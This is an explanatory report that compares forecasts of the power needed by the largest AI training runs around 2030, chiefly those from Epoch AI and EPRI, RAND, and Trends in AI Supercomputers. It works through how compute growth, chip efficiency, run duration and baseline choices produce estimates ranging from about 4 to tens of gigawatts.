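# Forecasts of multi-gigawatt AI training runs by 2030 and the assumptions behind them

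## What a forecast of training power measures

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running a large body of data through it on specialized chips, comparing its predictions with the data, adjusting its internal numbers and repeating. For the most advanced models, this takes many thousands of chips and several months. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest groups of chips now use as much power as a medium-sized city. Research organizations, companies and essayists have forecast how much power the largest single training run will need around 2030. Their forecasts range from about 4 gigawatts (GW), the low end of the forecast in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), to 100 GW in some essays. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, prepared that white paper for EPRI, a nonprofit energy research organization in the United States.

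A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average, so the lowest forecast for one AI model, 4 GW, is about five times the city's average draw. The highest, 100 GW, is about a thirteenth of US generating capacity, which EPRI puts at around 1,300 GW. Much of this 25-fold spread reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will grow, but some confusion comes from figures that look comparable but measure different things.

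### Runs, clusters and kinds of power

A training run is the entire computation that produces one AI model. It takes place on a cluster, a set of AI chips networked to work on the same run. The cluster is usually in one data center, but developers can also split a run between data centers at different sites, which is called distributed training. Google has trained its Gemini models this way, across more than one metropolitan area.

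The size of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. EPRI gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. That is about twenty times the figure for GPT-4.

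A data center's "power" can refer to several measurements. Power capacity is the most the data center is designed to draw, including cooling and other overhead. IT power is the part that feeds the computing equipment. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation*). Large AI data centers have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3, so overhead adds 10 to 30 percent to the electricity the IT equipment uses. Average draw is the power a site consumes on average over time, and it stays below capacity because the equipment rarely runs at its rated limit. EPRI's forecast refers to peak capacity, which a utility must be able to deliver at any moment, and "power" without a qualifier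 is best read the same way.

### From one chip to a facility

The power attributed to each chip rises as a forecast counts more of the equipment around it. Nvidia rates its H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at up to 700 W. This rating, the "thermal design power", is the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove, but it serves as a proxy for the most power the chip can sustain. A server with eight H100s also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and Nvidia gives its maximum power as about 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Large clusters also need storage servers, switches and optical links between the servers. Patel and Nishball add about 10 percent for these, which brings the total to roughly 1,400 W per chip, and EPRI uses about 1,500 W.

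Leaving out the power used outside the chips can halve an estimate. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, calculated that 50 million H100s would consume 35 GW, at 700 W each. With the power used outside the chips included, at 1,500 W per chip, they would need 75 GW.

xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. At 1,500 W per chip this comes to 150 MW, which is also the peak capacity that EPRI reports for the site at that stage. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW. The power of the largest known run thus rose about sevenfold between two models whose releases lie less than two years apart.

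The 150 MW figure is itself uncertain, because sources disagree about what it includes. EPRI treats it as the peak power of the entire facility. Patel and Nishball also estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, but they call it "critical IT power", which excludes cooling. They estimate that the cluster uses 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 180 MW, which is possible only if other loads add to the 150 MW. If they are right about the IT equipment, a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 would put the whole facility at 165 to 195 MW. The difference is small compared with a 25-fold spread between forecasts, but it affects any forecast that starts from Grok 3.

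Using average draw instead of rated power lowers the number. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a language model of 13 billion parameters. The chips were busy 93 percent of the time, but the server drew a median of 7.9 kW, below its rating of 10.2 kW. A stress test that pushed every chip and processor to its limit reached only 8.5 kW. One server is weak evidence about a cluster of thousands, where the chips also spend time exchanging data, so Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published results from runs on several servers. They found that intensive training drew on average no more than 76 percent of the rating. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and Nishball work, gives a somewhat higher figure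 of above 80 percent for AI training, compared with 50 to 60 percent for ordinary cloud computing.

The 12,500 servers behind Grok 3 have a combined rating of 127.5 MW, but would have drawn about 99 MW at the median that Latif and colleagues measured. Operators still build for the rating, because a shortage of power is worse for them than a surplus. Each rack at Brookhaven has a 70 kW supply for five servers with a combined rating of 51 kW, and Latif and colleagues conclude that a sixth server would fit without using any of the intended reserve. Because operators build capacity for the rating, a forecast of capacity should not be compared directly with electricity consumption statistics, which record the average.

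### One run, one site, one fleet, all of AI

A headline about AI's power demand may refer to a single training run, a single site, everything one developer operates, or all the AI computing in the world. In 2025 these quantities ranged from about 0.15 GW to more than 10 GW.

Sites are the easiest to observe because they appear in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI defines a data center as a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share an owner or operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", so a site is not necessarily a cluster. Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers marks as "Unclear" whether several of the largest planned sites will each form a single cluster, including Meta's campus in Louisiana and a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

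The largest site in operation in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimated that it had about 1,037 MW of IT power. The largest training run on record drew far less. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's database of models, still put it at "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026. Part of this gap is probably due to developers seldom publishing enough about their hardware for an outsider to estimate a run's power, and releasing models months after training began. A much larger run may already have taken place without appearing in the data.

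Even with full disclosure, a site's capacity would be a poor guide to the power of a training run. Amazon's campus for Anthropic could reportedly support one enormous run once it reaches 2 GW, but EPRI points out that Amazon may instead use it for smaller training jobs or for inference, the work of running finished models for users. A site's capacity can also change between a model's training and its release. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, and by its count Colossus grew from 100,000 in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, the month of Grok 3's release. Using the site's capacity on the release date would overstate the power of the run by a factor of two. Distributed training can lead to the opposite error, because a run spread across several sites can exceed the capacity of any one of them.

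A developer's fleet is all the computing capacity it owns or rents. The company that owns computing capacity is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of the original Colossus and Anthropic as its user. Training takes up only part of a fleet. EPRI, citing a press report, puts OpenAI's projected 2024 spending on computing at $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $3 billion covered all of that year's training, not just the largest run.

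EPRI assumes that AI worldwide had about 10 GW of capacity in 2025, half of it in the United States. Grok 3's training run accounted for about 1.5 percent of the worldwide total. That total has since risen quickly. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared it with the peak power use of New York State, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that reports Epoch AI's findings secondhand, gives about 30 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW plausible for all AI by 2030. The boldest essays forecast the same amount for a single cluster, which is a far stronger claim.

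### How growth in compute becomes growth in power

Most forecasts of a run's power begin with its training compute. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs two further quantities: hardware efficiency, meaning the operations per second that the equipment delivers per watt, and run duration, the number of days that the run lasts. Power multiplied by hardware efficiency gives operations per second, and multiplying this by the duration gives the total number of operations:

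training compute = power × hardware efficiency × run duration

Solved for power and applied to yearly growth factors, the relation becomes:

yearly power growth = compute growth / (hardware efficiency growth × duration growth)

A growth factor of 4 means that a quantity quadruples each year, and one of 1.4 that it rises by 40 percent.

GPT-4 and Grok 3 illustrate this relation. Patel and Nishball put the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster of about 20,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, at 6.28 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They put a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 99 × 10¹⁸ in the same number format, which is almost 16 times as fast. GPT-4's run lasted 90 to 100 days and Grok 3's perhaps 120, or about 1.26 times as long. Multiplying the increases in speed and duration gives twenty times the compute, which agrees with the estimates of the two runs. Those estimates probably rest on much the same facts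 about chips and days, so the agreement is not an independent check. Power rose only sevenfold because the newer cluster performed about 2.3 times as many operations per second for each watt.

EPRI performs the calculation with long-run averages. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, the efficiency of leading AI chips by 40 percent and the duration of runs by 26 percent:

4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27

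These figures imply that a run's power more than doubles every year. EPRI also measured the trend in power directly and found growth of 2.2 times a year, which is close enough given that the datasets differ. Quantities that stay constant don't affect the growth rate. For instance, large runs achieve only 30 to 40 percent of their chips' theoretical speed, but EPRI sees no clear trend in this share.

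The identity always holds for past runs, but using it to predict is riskier because the terms on the right influence one another. If developers stop making their runs longer, for example, the formula implies faster growth in power, assuming they buy enough extra chips to keep compute quadrupling. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, as EPRI acknowledges. The effect of better chips is also uncertain, since they could lower the power that a given run needs or lead developers to attempt a bigger run.

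Forecasters apply a growth rate to a baseline, the power and date from which the extrapolation starts, and over five years small differences in the rate produce large differences in the result. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW, doubling every year multiplies power by 32, to 4.8 GW. Growth of 2.27 times a year multiplies it by 60, to 9 GW, and growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 98, to nearly 15 GW. The highest of these rates is a quarter above the lowest, but its result is three times as large. An error in the baseline's power changes every later figure by the same proportion. If the facility behind Grok 3 needed 195 MW instead of 150, each figure would rise by 30 percent. An error of one year in the baseline's date matters more, because it changes the result by a full year's growth, a factor of two or more at these rates.

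## Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW

The most explicit forecast is in Epoch AI's August 2025 white paper for EPRI, which puts the largest training runs at 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI forecast training compute, hardware efficiency and run duration separately, then used the identity above to convert their growth rates into a growth rate for power.

Epoch AI expects compute and efficiency to keep growing at about their past rates, but it expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than before, which pushes its power forecast above the historical trend.

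### Growth in training compute

The forecast assumes that training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI study of models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018, and the forecast uses the rate since then.

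The interval reflects scatter in the data but not the analysts' choices, which have a larger effect. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Both were so large for their time that including them lowers the estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year, below the interval. Allowing the fitted line to jump at the break raises the estimate to 4.4 with the two systems and 4.8 without them. Excluding them is reasonable in a forecast about language models, but Epoch AI says it is not confident in its reading of the slowdown.

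As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4 times a year would give about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google unveiled Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that those models took 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3 is a better test, because the other two models were already in the data. It took 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, which implies growth of 4.8 times a year, near the top of the interval.

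Five years of growth at 4.2 times a year would multiply compute by about 1,300, from Grok 3's level to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030. EPRI gives several reasons to expect growth on this scale. Models have kept improving as compute increased, and investment in AI was already in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Compute has also kept growing through a decade of better algorithms, even though these by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given result by two thirds each year. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model in late 2024 with about a tenth of the compute of a comparable Meta model, the large American companies responded by announcing more spending.

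Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a more recent complication because they shift some computing from training to inference. EPRI argues that these models also need a lot of training, and that better training makes each answer cheaper to produce, but it concedes that they make the compute trend less certain. It also accepts that growth of 4 times a year has to end, "almost certainly by the 2030s", because the cost of the hardware roughly doubles every year. The forecast therefore assumes that the slowdown comes after 2030, and the confidence interval, which Epoch AI took from past data, does not account for the chance of an earlier slowdown.

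### Growth in hardware efficiency

The forecast assumes that hardware efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. The lower figure reflects only better chips, and the higher one also includes a switch to less precise arithmetic.

EPRI gets the 33 percent by averaging two trends. The energy efficiency of nine widely used AI chips improved by 40 percent a year, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60 percent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes the same trend as a doubling every two years. A larger dataset of about 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 gives only 26 percent, with an interval of 23 to 29 percent. The nine chips are closer to what the leading developers buy, but the estimate from the larger dataset is statistically more robust. Across computing as a whole, operations per unit of energy grew by 55 percent a year between 1950 and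 2000 and have grown by about 30 percent a year since, which doesn't support one estimate over the other. EPRI cites an estimate that today's kind of processor could still become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient, so physical limits are unlikely to matter by 2030.

The second source of growth is the number format. Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, and with fewer bits a number is less precise but quicker to process. Developers trained most recent large models in 16-bit formats. On paper, the same chips perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit formats, for the same power. DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8 bits when the white paper came out. EPRI's high figure assumes that the whole industry makes the switch within five years and gets the full doubling. Over five years a doubling is worth 15 percent a year:

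1.33 × 2^(1/5) = 1.53

EPRI rounds this down to 52 percent. It warns that the real gain could be smaller, because lower precision can harm training or leave more of the chip idle. The gain also comes only once, and if some of the runs behind the starting point already used 8 bits, the starting point already includes part of it.

The chips released around the time of the forecast fit its lower figure better than its higher one. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 performs 2.27 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the earlier H100 and is rated at 1,000 W instead of 700 W. That makes it 59 percent more efficient by simple division, or 62 percent by EPRI's calculation. The B200 began shipping two years after the H100, so the gain is 26 or 27 percent a year. Google's chips improved faster. Its TPU v6 was 67 percent more efficient than the TPU v5e, which had come out 13 months earlier.

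Nvidia has also advertised the B200 as 25 times as efficient as the H100, but that figure applies to particular inference workloads. EPRI does not use it because developers already optimize large training runs heavily, so peak speed is the fairer comparison. A forecaster who used the advertised figure would conclude that the power needed for training was about to fall.

A data center's efficiency depends on the power used by the whole facility, and the forecast assumes that overhead stays the same in proportion. Elsewhere in the white paper, EPRI puts total power per chip, including overhead, at close to 2,000 W for a B200 and 1,500 W for an H100. On those figures, the facility became about 70 percent more efficient in two years, or 30 percent a year. Later evidence suggests a smaller gain. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips accounted for only about 40 percent of the power used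 in leading AI data centers in December 2025, compared with 47 percent for an H100 with 1,500 W in total. If the 40 percent applies to a site filled with B200s, each one needs 2,500 W, and the improvement over the H100 falls to 17 percent a year. This calculation is rough because it combines a chip's rated maximum with a share of actual use, but it suggests that chip specifications alone may overstate the improvement.

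Data from whole sites in 2026 suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, and the record for IT power every 10 months over about the same period. Capacity therefore grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so capacity per watt grew by about 43 percent a year, in the middle of EPRI's range. This estimate is imprecise, because rounding the doubling times to whole months is enough on its own to allow any figure from 26 to 63 percent.

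Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, is the next test. Nvidia has recently released a new generation about every two years. At that pace, Rubin has to perform about 1.8 times as many peak operations per watt as Blackwell, in the same number format, to keep up growth of 33 percent a year. Growth of 40 percent would require almost twice as many. Comparing Rubin in 4 bits with Blackwell in 8 or 16 would mix the chip's improvement with the gain from the format, which the forecast counts separately.

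The forecast does not account for training in 4 bits. If that brought a second full doubling by 2030, efficiency would grow by about 75 percent a year, far above EPRI's range, and power would grow about 2.1 times a year instead of 2.6. Two full doublings are optimistic, given EPRI's doubts about the first. Developers could also use the extra speed for larger runs, in which case power growth would not slow.

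EPRI also assumes no change in utilization, the share of their theoretical speed that chips achieve in a real run. Epoch AI found a slight improvement, by a factor of 1.1 a year, but the sample had only 22 models and the uncertainty interval included no change. Five years of improvement at that rate would raise utilization from 35 to 56 percent and cut the power needed in 2030 by more than a third.

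### Growth in run duration

The forecast departs from past trends in one input, the duration of training runs. Durations have grown by 26 percent a year since 2010 across notable models of all sizes, and by about 50 percent a year since 2018 among the ten largest models at any time. EPRI assumes growth of only 10 to 20 percent a year from 2025 on. At that rate, runs of about 100 days, typical of recent large models, would last 160 to 250 days at the start of 2030. Among recent large models, Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run, at 180 days.

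The main argument for a slowdown comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T, who must choose a date S on which to buy chips and start training. An early start leaves more time to train. A late start gets better chips, because the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. By the deadline, each dollar has paid for this many operations:

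H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Here H₀ is the speed per dollar at the outset. A short delay raises the speed in proportion to g and reduces the remaining time in proportion to 1/(T − S). The best start date is the one at which the two effects cancel:

T − S = 1/g

A training run longer than a certain limit would lose to a rival that started later and finished on the same day. Considering only hardware, which improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, the limit is 3.6 years, too long to matter. But a developer who waits also gets better algorithms, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate improve at a rate of 0.541 a year. The two rates add up to 0.822, which lowers the limit to 1.22 years. EPRI's figure of 14 to 15 months for the longest sensible run comes from this calculation. If runs start at 100 days and lengthen by 26 percent a year, they would approach that limit in six years.

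The limit is probably lower. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues already suspected that it was too slow. Growing budgets are another reason to wait. They cut the limit to 6.5 months if a developer has to buy all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, the limit is 10.2 months, according to a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. In a separate update, Epoch AI applied newer estimates to the original case of improving hardware and algorithms. It assumed that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware speed per dollar grows by 35 percent. This gave a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

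Epoch AI also remeasured the training durations of the largest language models and found that they had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace, runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, though the interval for this date stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth from 100 days in early 2025 to 8.6 months in early 2030 would average 21 percent a year. EPRI's assumption of 10 to 20 percent is therefore compatible with the newer limit, and slightly stricter. EPRI also bases its assumption on competition between developers, who have been releasing new models every few months and don't want to wait most of a year for a run to finish.

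The simple model behind the limit assumes that developers buy their chips. A developer that rents a small part of a large cloud provider's capacity could wait until shortly before the deadline and then train on many more chips at once, making the run shorter and its power draw higher. The model also leaves out breakdowns and uncertainty about future hardware, which favor shorter runs. For the largest runs, most of the omissions make 8.6 months look more like an upper limit than a typical length.

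### Combining the three inputs

A single calculation with the middle of each range gives the central result. The midpoints, taken as geometric means because growth rates multiply, are 4.2 for compute, 1.42 for efficiency and 1.15 for duration:

4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.57

This is EPRI's main estimate, rounded to 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty around it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random inputs. Each trial draws a value for each input from its range, then divides compute growth by the other two inputs to get the growth in power. The inputs follow log-normal distributions, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Of the resulting growth rates, 10 percent were below 2.2 times a year and 10 percent were above 2.9.

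These percentiles can also be checked by hand. If all three ranges are 90 percent intervals, the standard deviations of the logarithms are about 0.094 for compute, 0.041 for efficiency and 0.026 for duration. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.106. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, which here is 0.135, or a factor of 1.145 on the original scale. Dividing 2.57 by 1.145 gives a 10th percentile of 2.2, and multiplying gives a 90th percentile of 2.9.

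The simulated range is narrower than the range from combining the most extreme inputs, because the simulation draws each input independently and the extremes rarely coincide. If compute grew at its slowest rate while efficiency and duration grew at their fastest, power would grow by a factor of 2.0 a year. The opposite combination gives a factor of 3.3.

However, the percentiles shouldn't be read as the odds for 2030. The simulation treats EPRI's two efficiency figures as the edges of a distribution, but EPRI calls them "plausible reference scenarios" and says they are not bounds. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that the compute trend breaks or electricity runs short. The figures of 2.2 to 2.9 are best understood as the range of growth rates if developers keep scaling up and can get the power.

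### From 80 MW to 16 GW

The growth rates need a starting point, and the white paper contains three candidates. The text mentions a baseline of "around 100 MW in early 2025", Grok 3 needed 150 MW, and an appendix on methods gives the fitted trend line a value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Only the last reproduces the published forecast:

80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

The exponent is five, so "2030" means the beginning of that year. Three years of growth give 0.9 to 2.0 GW at the beginning of 2028, which EPRI rounds to 1 to 2 GW. The central rate of 2.6 leads to 9.5 GW in 2030. Other choices of starting power and date change the results considerably:

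| Starting power in early 2025 | Date of forecast | At 2.2 times a year | At 2.6 times a year | At 2.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | Start of 2028 | 0.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 2.0 GW |
| 80 MW | Start of 2030 | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 100 MW | Start of 2030 | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW | 20.5 GW |
| 150 MW | Start of 2030 | 7.7 GW | 17.8 GW | 30.8 GW |
| 80 MW | End of 2030 | 9.1 GW | 24.7 GW | 47.6 GW |

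The same growth rates would have produced a forecast of 8 to 31 GW with Grok 3 as the baseline. The original forecast is 9 to 48 GW for the end of 2030 rather than the beginning, a difference that is easy to miss when two forecasts are both labeled "by 2030".

Epoch AI fitted a line to the power of the five largest models at each point since 2012, where that power was known. It did not start from Grok 3 because a single record run can be far above the trend, and extrapolating from it would carry that excess forward for five years. The line describes a typical large run, so Epoch AI moved it up to the 80th percentile of the scatter to represent the largest ones. Under a normal distribution, about one large run in five would still be above the raised line.

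Both of the best-known record runs were above the forecast's trend line. The line is at about 19 MW when GPT-4 was released, but GPT-4 needed 22 MW. It doesn't reach Grok 3's 150 MW until October 2025, eight months after that model came out. The forecast is thus somewhat conservative about the level of power. If the record in 2030 is as far above the line as Grok 3 was, the largest run will need more power than the forecast implies, even if the growth rate is right.

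*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), written for Epoch AI in July 2026, says that training a leading model could require 10 GW "by the end of the decade, if trends continue". This agrees with the central estimate of 9.5 GW for the start of 2030. It fits the historical growth of 2.2 times a year equally well if the end of the decade means the end of 2030, so it doesn't show which growth rate Epoch AI now prefers.

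For August 2026, the forecast implied a largest training run of about 280 to 440 MW, well above the roughly 100 MW in Poleg's chart. The gap is only weak evidence against the faster growth rates, because the chart shows average power draw and misses undisclosed runs.

The forecast could also look too high for a while and still come close in 2030. It spreads the slowdown in the growth of training durations evenly over five years. If durations instead kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year until they reached 8.6 months, late in 2027, and then stopped growing, the central values for compute and efficiency would imply that power grows by a factor of only 2.1 a year until then and 3 a year afterwards. The largest run would need 0.8 GW at the start of 2028, a little over half the central estimate for that date, but 6.9 GW at the start of 2030, well within the range of 4 to 16 GW.

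### Do shorter runs lead to larger clusters?

The most serious doubt about the forecast, which EPRI acknowledges, is that developers who can't make runs longer may accept slower growth in compute instead of buying more chips. The simulation doesn't allow for this.

Epoch AI found that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, with more chips and faster chips responsible for the rest. If compute grew 4.2 times a year and run durations grew 1.5 times, cluster speed must have grown 2.8 times a year. If duration growth fell to 1.15 times a year, developers would have to increase cluster speed 3.65 times a year to keep compute on its trend. After five years, their clusters would be almost four times as fast as clusters that had followed the old trend.

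If developers keep expanding clusters at the old pace instead, compute will grow only 3.2-fold a year. That is below the confidence interval's lower bound of 3.6, so it rarely occurs in the simulation. Power would about double each year, roughly as before. In this case, the slowdown in duration reduces compute but doesn't affect power.

EPRI finds faster cluster growth most doubtful if growth in run duration falls to 10 percent, because clusters would then have to make up the largest shortfall. It sees less of a problem at 20 percent. In favor of faster cluster growth, it points out that compute growth has been stable through many changes in the industry. This may be because a larger run needs a larger model, more data and preliminary experiments, all of which take time to prepare, so compute may have a natural pace that developers try to maintain however they can. Announced plans for sites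 of several gigawatts also suggest that developers are willing to build faster. The argument against faster cluster growth is cost, since developers have to buy more chips for larger clusters, whereas longer runs gave them more compute from chips they already had.

Past data can't settle the question because duration grew throughout the period. Compute and cluster size both followed steady trends, and developers could have been aiming for either. Epoch AI also leaves the question open, and mentions spreading runs over several clusters as another way to keep compute growing.

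Efficiency has a weaker form of the same problem, since better chips may lead to larger runs instead of lower power. If the simulation let these inputs move together, trials with slow duration growth would tend to have slow compute growth too. This would remove many of the highest results and lower the central estimate.

This is why EPRI shows a second forecast in the same chart, which continues the 2.2-fold yearly growth in power. This forecast assumes only that the motive to scale up persists, and it requires no view on why clusters have grown or how the inputs influence one another. It leads to 4.1 GW in 2030, the same as the 10th percentile of the simulation. Even the low end of the range therefore corresponds to power growing as fast as it has since 2018, and anything above 4 GW depends on growth speeding up.

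A modest slowdown would put power demand below the forecast range of 4 to 16 GW. EPRI measured slightly slower growth when it looked at the ten largest models instead of the five largest, and over 15 years: 2.1 times a year, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.3. Starting from 80 MW, growth at these rates would give 3.3 GW, with a range of 2.6 to 5.1 GW.

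## RAND's forecast and the trend in the largest clusters

Two other forecasts from 2025 fall near the middle of EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW. RAND, a policy research organization, puts the largest training run at 8 GW by 2030, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the largest cluster at 9 GW in June 2030. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim worked on both, but the methods differ. RAND extrapolated training compute, as EPRI did, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated the trend in the largest clusters. Power grows much faster in RAND's forecast, which ends at a similar figure only because it starts from a far lower one, so the two results support each other less than they seem to.

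### RAND's forecast of 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030

Pilz, Mahmood and Heim published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* in early 2025. According to its key findings, as given in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, a single training run could need up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if training compute keeps growing as it has. Between those two years, power demand would grow about 2.83 times a year.

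The key findings don't give the growth rates of compute, efficiency and duration behind this figure, but the identity that connects them narrows the possibilities. If compute grows 4.2 times a year, as in EPRI's forecast, efficiency and duration together have to grow 1.48 times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the efficiency of large clusters has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, duration would grow 1.11 times a year in EPRI's case, or 1.32 times if compute grew fivefold. Duration could keep growing at its recent rate of 1.4 times a year only if compute grew 5.3 times. RAND's figures therefore fit best with training runs that lengthen more slowly than before, which EPRI also assumes. This reconstruction is imprecise, because rounding to whole gigawatts alone would allow annual growth in power of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.1 times.

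RAND's figure for 2028 agrees with an older estimate that was not based on training compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculates the power of past clusters from the number of chips, the rated power of their servers and the PUE of the data center. It finds that power grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.6. Starting from Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 35 MW, this trend reaches 1 GW during 2028. Two more years of the same growth would lead to a little under 5 GW in 2030, so reaching RAND's 8 GW would require faster growth.

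Grok 3 made RAND's second milestone, 8 GW at the start of 2030, easier to reach. If RAND's growth rate also applied before 2028, the largest run at the start of 2025 would have needed about 44 MW, but Grok 3 needed 150 MW. From that level, power demand needs to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year to reach the milestone, the same as the historical rate. The 8 GW forecast is therefore easier to defend than the acceleration originally used to derive it.

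RAND specifies a single location because its report is about whether American sites can get enough power. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim worry that long waits for grid connections and permits will push companies to build abroad. They also note that developers could use distributed training to spread the 8 GW over several locations. RAND has since studied the grid in *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*.

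The same report gives much larger figures for all AI data centers worldwide, 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. These are based on growth in the supply of AI chips and don't estimate how many chips one developer will use for one model. They are easy to confuse with the forecast for a training run. For example, the "10 gigawatts" in TweakTown's headline is the capacity that AI data centers worldwide might add in 2025.

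RAND's worldwide forecast grows by a factor of 1.7 a year between 2027 and 2030, more slowly than its forecast for a single run. The largest run would account for about 2.4 percent of the total in 2030, up from roughly 0.9 percent in 2028. Extending the worldwide forecast back to 2025 at the same rate gives about 24 GW. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of that year. It calculates this from the sales of the five largest chip makers and multiplies by 2.5 to account for networking, cooling and other equipment. Worldwide capacity was therefore at or above the extended forecast in 2025, although this doesn't show that the largest run was also on or ahead of its forecast.

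### Extrapolating the clusters themselves

Pilz and Heim produced the second forecast with James Sanders and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI. They first had to build a dataset, because there was no comprehensive public list of AI clusters. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, relies on voluntary submissions, and cloud companies have little reason to take expensive machines out of service to run its benchmark. The team searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They included a system if it was on one campus, had chips suitable for training AI, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found 501 systems from January 2019 to February 2025, plus 225 older ones.

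The growth rates come from a much smaller group, the 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating. The team used reported power figures where they existed and otherwise estimated power from the number and type of chips, with an allowance for other equipment and cooling. The figures therefore refer to power capacity, not IT power.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the following growth rates and projections:

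| Quantity | Yearly growth (90 percent interval) | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, in 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 times (2.4 to 2.7) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times (1.5 to 1.8) | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power capacity | 2.0 times (1.6 to 2.2) | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9 times (1.8 to 2.1) | $7 billion | $200 billion |

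Performance grew faster than power because efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.43, almost identical to the lower of EPRI's two figures, 1.33. Most of the improvement came in steps, as operators adopted each new generation of chips, while better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5 percent a year. But the team assumed that chips account for a fixed share of the equipment's power, so the estimate can't show whether networks and other equipment have started to use a larger share, as Epoch AI's later data suggest.

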